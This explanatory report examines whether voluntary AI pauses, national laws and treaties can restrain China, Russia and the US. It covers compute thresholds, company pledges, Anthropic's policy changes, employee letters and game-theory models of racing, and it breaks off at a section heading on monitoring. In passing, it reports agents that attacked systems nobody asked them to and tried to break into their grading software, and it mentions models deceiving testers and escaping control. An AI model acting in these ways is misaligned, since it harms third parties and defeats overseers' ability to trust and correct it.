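# Whether international AI restraint can bind China, Russia and other states, and the limits of voluntary pauses

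## What an AI pause is and what it means to bind a government

An AI pause is a halt to training or developing AI models beyond a stated level, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A company can impose a pause on itself because it controls its own training runs. It cannot stop training runs in other countries, least of all those a foreign government funds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, wrote on 6 December 2026 that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He rated the chances of China joining as "very low" but thought it worth trying, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

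A government can order every AI developer on its territory to pause, which no company can do. But no court or police force can force the major powers to impose a pause, or to keep one in place after they have promised it.

Proposals differ in what they would stop, but they mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a worldwide ban on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety can be guaranteed. The proposal exempted narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. A slowdown is a weaker measure, in which development continues at a deliberately reduced speed. Amodei (2026) calls this "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical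 progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

### What goes into a frontier model

Developers train a frontier model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be trillions, using enormous quantities of text and other data until the model performs well. Training requires specialised chips to do the arithmetic and data centres to house, power and cool them. It also requires researchers to devise algorithms, the methods and software that determine how much a model learns from a given amount of arithmetic. Engineers call that arithmetic "compute" and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as one multiplication.

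A handful of countries hold most of these inputs. American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of those, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML and memory that comes largely from South Korea. China also designs and makes AI chips, but they are less capable, and US export controls limit what it can buy abroad. The United States has the largest share of the world's AI data centres, followed by China. Most leading researchers work in one of those two countries, with smaller groups in countries such as Britain, Canada and France. Russia has capable mathematicians and programmers but far less of the hardware.

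This distribution determines how much a pause by one country could achieve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, took the American lead over China to be about seven months. These figures measure the gaps between competitors, not how far any of them is from a dangerous model, which Scher and colleagues admit is unclear.

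The inputs also differ in how easily an outsider can observe them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A frontier training run takes thousands of expensive chips, and a building full of them draws a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and inspectors can count them. Most proposals therefore rely on a compute threshold above which the rules apply. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference that suggests little agreement about where danger begins. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model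 released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as they would allow.

Algorithms are much harder to control than chips. A researcher can carry a new training method across a border in her head, and a better method produces a stronger model from the same chips. Finke warns that a cap on training compute, even one below what developers commonly use, would not amount to a pause, because better data and algorithms would keep improving capabilities. To address this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some kinds of AI research, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

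### Why some people want a pause and others oppose one

Most proposals stem from the fear of losing control of AI. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that AI much smarter than humans would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. Expert opinion varies widely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task.

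Amodei's concern is more immediate. AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI (recursive self-improvement), and he fears that this process could advance faster than people can understand it. He also points to a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could seize control of machines across the internet.

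Advocates also give reasons that may persuade a government that doubts the extinction argument. Criminals or terrorists could use a strong model to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. AI could also make war more likely, because a state that expects a rival's AI to undermine its nuclear deterrent has a motive to strike first, while the deterrent still works.

A pause would be of little use unless someone did something with the time. Amodei thinks the pause proposals of 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He argues that they can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues have a much longer halt in mind, potentially decades. Finke suggests something in between, a fixed period during which a new international organisation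 would work out the conditions for resuming. The length matters a good deal for binding governments, because over decades leaders change, chips and algorithms improve, and every party has many more opportunities to cheat.

Opponents first object that a pause would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a long delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He also fears that a rival would take advantage of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This conflicts less with his December remark than it appears to, because a pause that China verifiably joined would address his worry about authoritarian states, although it would still delay the benefits.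 Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors.

Critics with different political views raise the objection about concentrated power. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, an opinion article opposing Senator Sanders's proposed pause, argues that heavy rules would shield today's leading companies from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but objects to the industry policing itself, and notes that the company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown was also winning the race. Governments could also abuse the power to enforce a pause. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the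 present course does.

### Four kinds of restraint

People use "pause" and "commitment" for promises that vary widely in how binding they are, depending on who makes them and what happens if someone breaks them.

A company pledge is a public promise that no law or treaty obliges the company to keep. A company that breaks one may lose staff, customers or its reputation, but it usually faces no other consequence. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on safety controls and auditing that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A pledge also doesn't apply to companies that do not sign it, a weakness that Fortune (2024) noted in an earlier pledge at an AI summit in Seoul.

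A national law binds the people and companies in a government's jurisdiction, and the government can punish those who disobey. The nearest AI example is from a bloc of states. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and regulators can fine those who ignore them. Governments can also act abruptly. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. But the US government cannot give that order to a laboratory in Shanghai, and a government can undo its own rules. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January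 2025.

In a political declaration, states make promises that they deliberately leave without legal force. A state that breaks them faces protest and embarrassment but has broken no law. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and committed them politically to cooperate on the risks. Meetings are weaker still, since states can attend without promising anything. All 193 members of the United Nations took part in a dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026, which Brookings describes as the first of its kind, but taking part did not commit them to any limits.

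A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that accept it. If one of them breaks it, the others may be entitled to suspend their own compliance. They may also impose sanctions or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and neither it nor any treaty in force sets a ceiling on AI training.

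Some advocates hope to start with the weaker forms and move to the stronger ones. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe a sequence in which companies agree on a standard and a way to check compliance, the US government writes the standard into law, and it eventually promotes the standard abroad. When they wrote in September 2026, the sequence had stalled at an early stage. The companies had not agreed on a standard, Trump had indicated he was not interested, and Beijing had rejected the idea of slowing down.

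### Three senses of "bind"

The word "bind" is also ambiguous. When people disagree about whether a treaty would bind China, they sometimes mean different things by the word, even if the treaty's terms are as specific as a US-Chinese agreement to train no model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The agreement would legally bind both governments from the day it took effect, even if no one could enforce it. That obligation would define what counts as a violation and give other states grounds to respond, but it would not by itself stop a determined government. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons, although Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

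A government's interests can also bind it, when it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Finke thinks that great powers would have few material reasons to comply with an AI agreement, and that the main one would be the damage a violation did to their reputation. That damage would be greatest if states with and without advanced AI kept trading profitably, which he considers uncertain. Fear of the technology could be another reason to comply. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says US–China talks require "mutual self-interest" rather than mutual trust. But interests change, and a leader who comes to suspect that the other side is cheating, or that the dangers were exaggerated, may see no further reason to hold back.

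Finally, a government may be physically unable to violate the agreement, even if it wants to. It might lack the chips, or its chips might run only with a digital key from each of the other parties, so that any of them could halt a forbidden project by withholding its key. Finke discusses this arrangement as a hope but assumes in his analysis that it does not exist. Later sections examine whether each kind of restraint can bind the United States, China and Russia in each of these three senses.

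A restraint can work in one of these senses and fail in another. Amodei described an outcome that he called more realistic than a global pause. In AsiaOne's summary, democracies would constrain China through security measures and export controls, while the Chinese Communist Party would limit its own AI development because the technology threatened its rule. China would be restrained by a partial physical limit and the Party's own interest, without a treaty or any other legal obligation.

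An agreement that relied only on existing control of the chip supply would bind China far more tightly than the United States. China's access to the best chips depends on decisions in Washington, Taipei and The Hague. The United States designs those chips and has the most data centres, and the foreign suppliers that could in principle cut it off are in places that rely heavily on American protection. Beijing would probably want some means of stopping American data centres too before it signed an agreement.

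## What company pauses and open letters can and cannot restrain

A pledge by an American AI company has no direct effect on a laboratory in China or Russia. It can affect one only through a series of decisions by other people. For an employee's open letter asking for slower development to restrain a foreign laboratory, her managers first have to agree and change what the company trains. The US government then has to adopt the restraint as policy, both to bind domestic competitors that did not volunteer and to have something to offer in negotiations. Its diplomats have to obtain a matching promise from the Chinese or Russian government, which has to impose it on its own companies, ministries and armed forces.

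Any of these people can keep a letter from slowing a foreign laboratory. Managers may sign it and go on training models. A company may stop while its competitors continue. The president may prefer to race, or the legislature may pass nothing. The rival may refuse to negotiate, or may agree and cheat. If each of the four decisions after the signature had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the foreign laboratory would slow down one time in sixteen. Nobody knows the real odds, and two governments could agree on a limit that no company had asked for. But the letters and pledges of 2023 to 2026 mostly stalled at the company or the home government, well before anyone negotiated a limit with Beijing.

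### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

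No leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that year and released its first chatbot in November. Anthropic and Google also released stronger models by the end of the year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not present this as compliance. An outsider would have struggled to tell a pause from an ordinary gap between models.

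The White House commitments of July 2023 were less ambitious. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test models before release, to label AI-generated content and to protect their model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. None promised to train less. Nine more companies joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford scored the sixteen signatories on their public disclosures and gave them about half marks on average, but only 17% for protecting weights. That low score matters for restraining rivals because a foreign government that can steal a model gains little from its maker's decision to pause.

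At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies came closer to promising a pause. Each agreed to publish a plan naming the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. One signatory, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them. In its statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the safety plans but added that governments needed to enforce transparency about them.

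METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety plans in early 2025, and Zhipu was not among them. That April, OpenAI added to its plan that it might change its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If other companies adopt similar clauses, one careless developer could lead them all to loosen their commitments.

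### Anthropic's promise to stop training

Anthropic had made the most specific promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of danger and the safeguards each level required. The company would pause training if its models became more dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready, and would resume only once they were. Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and could amend the policy. A revision in October 2024 already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

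In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and safety goals. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves most of the strict requirements to the second list. Anthropic said that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went on, and that tests often gave no clear answer about whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company could not achieve some of the security required at the higher levels. It would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

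The company with the clearest commitment to halt withdrew it and, as far as the public record shows, had never stopped a training run under the old rule. Its first reason is reasonable, but every developer in every country could give the same one, and a pause that depends on each of them rejecting it will not last long.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents attacked targets including the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs. It disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026, and Altman said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause came after the damage was done, and it did not oblige any other developer to stop.

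A week later employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei also signed. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) noted that by early August there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever.

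The signatories asked Washington to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described these as tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). No one named a date or a trigger, so there was no specific commitment to break. The request does address a real gap, because a government that decided to slow down today would have few ways to prove to another government that it had done so.

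### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

Amodei went further on 12 September, in the first of his two essays. He proposed three steps, only one of which a company could take on its own. Under that step, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once. The other steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries, which he said would partly need government support for legal reasons, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, all expressed agreement within hours, according to Trent's (2026) hostile commentary *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, which calls the proposal a moat around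 the leading companies.

The second essay, published on 30 November, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights before starting. No incident had prompted the delay. 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese site DoNews, in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from core research to safety, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed over 18,000 security vulnerabilities.

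Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Four such delays in a row would use up nearly all of a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. A six-week delay therefore seriously sets a company back against its American rivals, but it is too short to provide the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei hopes for.

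Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add twelve weeks in total. Amodei called the trial a small first step and proposed that legislation set a wait of 60 to 90 days.

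The law he outlined would combine that wait with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a power to set the pace of frontier development. He would let states pass stricter rules than the federal government, and would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they had complied with the new rules (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic had earlier proposed a framework with some of these measures. As The Decoder described it, frontier developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, disclose serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. An official scheme would rate and assign evaluators to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

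Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that no purely domestic slowdown could be long enough. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement was probably unavoidable. Amodei wrote little about such an agreement in November but addressed it on 6 December.

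In his statement, he ruled out a pause by Anthropic alone or by the American industry alone. He would join a global pause only if it was verifiable and included China, and he thought such a pause even less likely to last than to begin. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quoted his fuller account of the slowdown he considered more realistic, in which democracies would regulate their own developers. Chip controls, better laboratory security and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, would hold China back far enough to make that regulation feasible. Negotiation would be limited to matters such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses.

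The position is coherent, but a voluntary pause was supposed to come before China's agreement. Anthropic would stop after China had agreed, so its promise gives Beijing no reason to agree. Beijing had dismissed the September proposal as fearmongering. On 8 December it responded by calling for a global governance framework, but it did not offer to pause.

### What can hold a company to its word

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government backs them with serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can write an alarming report, which is useful, but she cannot fine the company or stop a training run. If the company disliked her conclusions, it could in principle end the arrangement, just as it rewrote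 its scaling policy.

Investors add to the pressure. Karpf noted that Amodei's concern had not led him to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead on 19 November. International Business Times reported that OpenAI was telling its staff to embrace Wall Street pressure before a listing planned for 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recorded that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the November essay, which is a little evidence that investors will tolerate restraint. But one morning's trading after a six-week delay is very weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year's delay, during which customers could move to a competitor's better model.

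A more basic problem is that some competitors have not signed. Leicht observed that not all of the frontier industry supports pacing, and that if one major developer defected, almost as much risk would remain as before. The obvious remedy is for companies to pause together, and Alaga and Schuett set out a scheme for this in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work, and the others, once notified, would pause theirs. They would study the danger, put safeguards in place and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

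American antitrust law makes a joint pause risky because it restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and a promise to train or release fewer models might look like one. A company that slows down alone avoids this risk but leaves its competitors free to continue. Leicht and Singer noted that the president might be able to use antitrust law to break up an industry agreement. Companies could ask for an exemption, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse by the largest companies. With or without an exemption, the companies would need the cooperation of a government that has so far opposed a slowdown.

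Companies have even less control over armed forces. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their employers to resist the pressure. A refusal can harm the supplier that makes it and still leave the military with the capability it wanted. It has no effect on suppliers to the Chinese or Russian armed forces.

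### The US government's response

President Trump answered the September essay within a day, telling reporters in Ireland that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Hopkins, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*). He added that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his position to a view that AI leadership is a contest with China and requires minimal regulation at home. He held the same position in December, when The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reported that he had rejected restrictions because they would give China an edge.

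The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six companies signed on 29 September, did not change this. The companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits and board scrutiny. None of these limits how much anyone may train or restrains the government's own AI work. Basu summed up the accord as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding, but a binding duty to conduct audits would still let the companies set the pace of development.

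Congress could impose limits that the president does not want, though if he vetoed them it would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. In September Garekar described it as divided and inactive, and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. More proposals have appeared since. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026):

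| Proposal | Main provisions | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A similar regulator; approval required before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A similar regulator; government evaluators inside companies; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

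Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government direct power over the pace of AI development, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than Amodei's estimate of the American lead. Political conditions may improve. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were building.

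Amodei also asked Congress for three export-control measures, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. They are meant to keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them, or to track where the chips go. They would restrain China without limiting any American training run. A Chinese official reading the American record in December 2026 would find several active efforts to slow China and no law or order that slows the United States.

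### What pledges have achieved

Voluntary promises have changed some behaviour. Before September 2023, no frontier developer had published a policy tying its safeguards to the dangers of its models. By early 2025 a dozen companies had, and the Seoul commitments gave them a deadline. Many of the policies were vague, and signatories could rewrite them, but they gave outsiders a written standard for criticising a company. The use of embedded evaluators may be spreading in a similar way. Anthropic committed to them in September and had begun working with some by November. Between those dates, according to Amodei, the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry.

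He attributes such changes to a "race to the top". When a safety practice attracts someone to Anthropic, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is testimony from an interested party. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would give competitors a false impression of how much it matters. Recruitment could only influence companies that compete for the same people, and few of those companies are in China or Russia.

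Pledges can also produce evidence that spreads more easily than the pledges themselves. If evaluators inside a company document that a model deceived its testers, researchers elsewhere can look for the same behaviour in their own models. Singer expects that China's position may well change as its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their models. He also warns that the science of verifying developers' actions is at an early stage. A voluntary trial is a low-risk way to develop it, because evaluators can make mistakes at a company without the diplomatic consequences of a failed inspection between governments.

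Open letters and essays have most clearly succeeded in bringing AI restraint to leaders' attention. Reporters questioned Trump about a slowdown the day after Amodei proposed one, and China's foreign ministry has had to comment on Amodei's proposals twice. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, though it doesn't commit either side to train less. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking a global mechanism for AI safety and hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to secure an agreement, DoNews reported. It is hard to say how much of this the letters and essays caused, because the attack by OpenAI's agents would have alarmed governments without them.

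Lifland wants the United States to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. A pause might persuade Beijing because the United States would visibly be sacrificing progress. But the signal would have to come from the American government. If Anthropic alone stopped, Chinese officials would see one company falling behind OpenAI and Google while the president promised to win.

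## Why rivals race and how much monitoring would deter cheating

Two governments can both be afraid of AI and still race to build it. Suppose each must choose between pausing and advancing, and neither can see what the other has chosen. Both may pause, both may advance, or one may advance alone while the other waits. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gave each outcome a value for a leading country and a follower:

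| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. A country that advances AI alone gets all the control, and if both make the same choice they split it equally. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both values is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 90% of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5. If only one advances, it gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2, and the other gets 80% of 1, minus 0.2, or 0.6. If both advance, each gets 60% of 3, minus 0.8, or 1.0.

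An American official who trusted these numbers would want to advance regardless of what China did. If China paused, the US would get 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If China advanced, the US would get 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A Chinese official would reason the same way, so both countries would advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not solve it, because a government that has promised to pause still does better by advancing in secret. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the popular version of the argument as "if we don't build it, then they will" and then disputes it.

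### When leaders are afraid of winning

The dilemma exists only if a country expects to gain by advancing alone. In Gan's example, leaders put the risk of a lone advance at 20%. If they put it above 34%, they would value advancing alone less than a mutual pause. They would have no reason to cheat on a rival that kept its word, though they would still race against one that didn't. If they were certain that any winner would lose control of the AI, advancing would only reduce their payoff by 0.8, so they would pause whatever the rival did.

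Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, calculated when two identical countries would race. Each can develop AI carefully or hurry. Let A be the value of getting there first and B the value of getting there second. Let x be the chance, below one half, that a careful country beats a hurrying one, and c the harm that either country's haste does to both. Against a careful rival, hurrying raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, both countries hurry. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and x is 30%, the gain is 1.6, so leaders will race if they think haste does harm worth 1 but can cooperate if they think it does harm worth 3.

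Even then, a country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too. Whether both countries take care or both hurry, neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest for superintelligence a trust dilemma for this reason. They argue that racing is extremely dangerous under the same assumptions usually used to justify an American race: that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states put survival first. A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma because inspectors only have to reassure governments that would rather comply, not catch a government that wants to cheat.

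The country that is behind in an AI race has more reason to take risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the technology, while one that pauses for safety moves more slowly but may still win. By the paper's formulas, two equally capable rivals with little doubt about the technology, in a winner-takes-all contest, would race if they thought losing control was less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did. In between, each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. When one country is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard races, because the leader's pause gives the laggard its best chance of overtaking. The laggard therefore has to fear losing control more than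 the leader does before it will pause.

The incentive to race depends as much on what states expect to gain by winning as on their fear of losing. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. If he is right, racing states overestimate both the gains from winning and the danger of losing. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

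Roussel and colleagues think that leaders' fear of losing control is rising, and cite opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. These are weak evidence about current leaders. President Trump has revoked the order, and his view that whoever wins with AI wins fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the alternatives. The rest of this section therefore assumes the harder case, in which each government would cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

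### How long a leader can pause alone

A leader that pauses without an agreement uses up its lead. How fast depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Some comes from its own research, and some from diffusion, the spread of knowledge that the leader has already developed. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up with a halted leader after

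T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u)

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose the follower advances by 4.9 units a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion, so u is 3.9. A six-month lead is a gap of 29.4 units, and δ is 3.9 divided by 29.4, or about 13%. Once the leader stops producing new knowledge, the follower slows down because there is less and less left to copy. After six months it is still about 9 units behind and gaining only about 2.2 a month. It needs roughly another six months to catch up, so it takes about twelve months to close a six-month lead.

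The doubling is an input to Gan's model rather than a finding. He took both the six months and the twelve from judgements by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would reconcile them. In his full model, where research also speeds up over time, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly. With no diffusion and a constant research speed, a six-month lead would last six months.

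The extra time is also limited, because the follower's research continues. In the full model, a leader that pauses for more than twelve months is overtaken, and one that pauses for exactly twelve has no lead left when it restarts. If the leader spends those twelve months on safety research, Gan puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 29%, compared with 80% when both countries race. The size of this reduction depends on his assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, the risk falls only from 99% to 94%.

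A leader that slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example, matching that pace takes less than 1% of the leader's compute. But the leader would have almost no time to respond to a burst of progress. Some domestic rules can also increase the danger. Gan tested a rule that makes researchers use a model from some months earlier, which resembles the waiting period Amodei wants in law. The rule reduced the risk from the leader's AI alone from 75% to 68%. With a follower in the race, it raised the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slowed the leader late in the process and let the follower draw close when both had dangerous models.

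### How much monitoring an agreement needs

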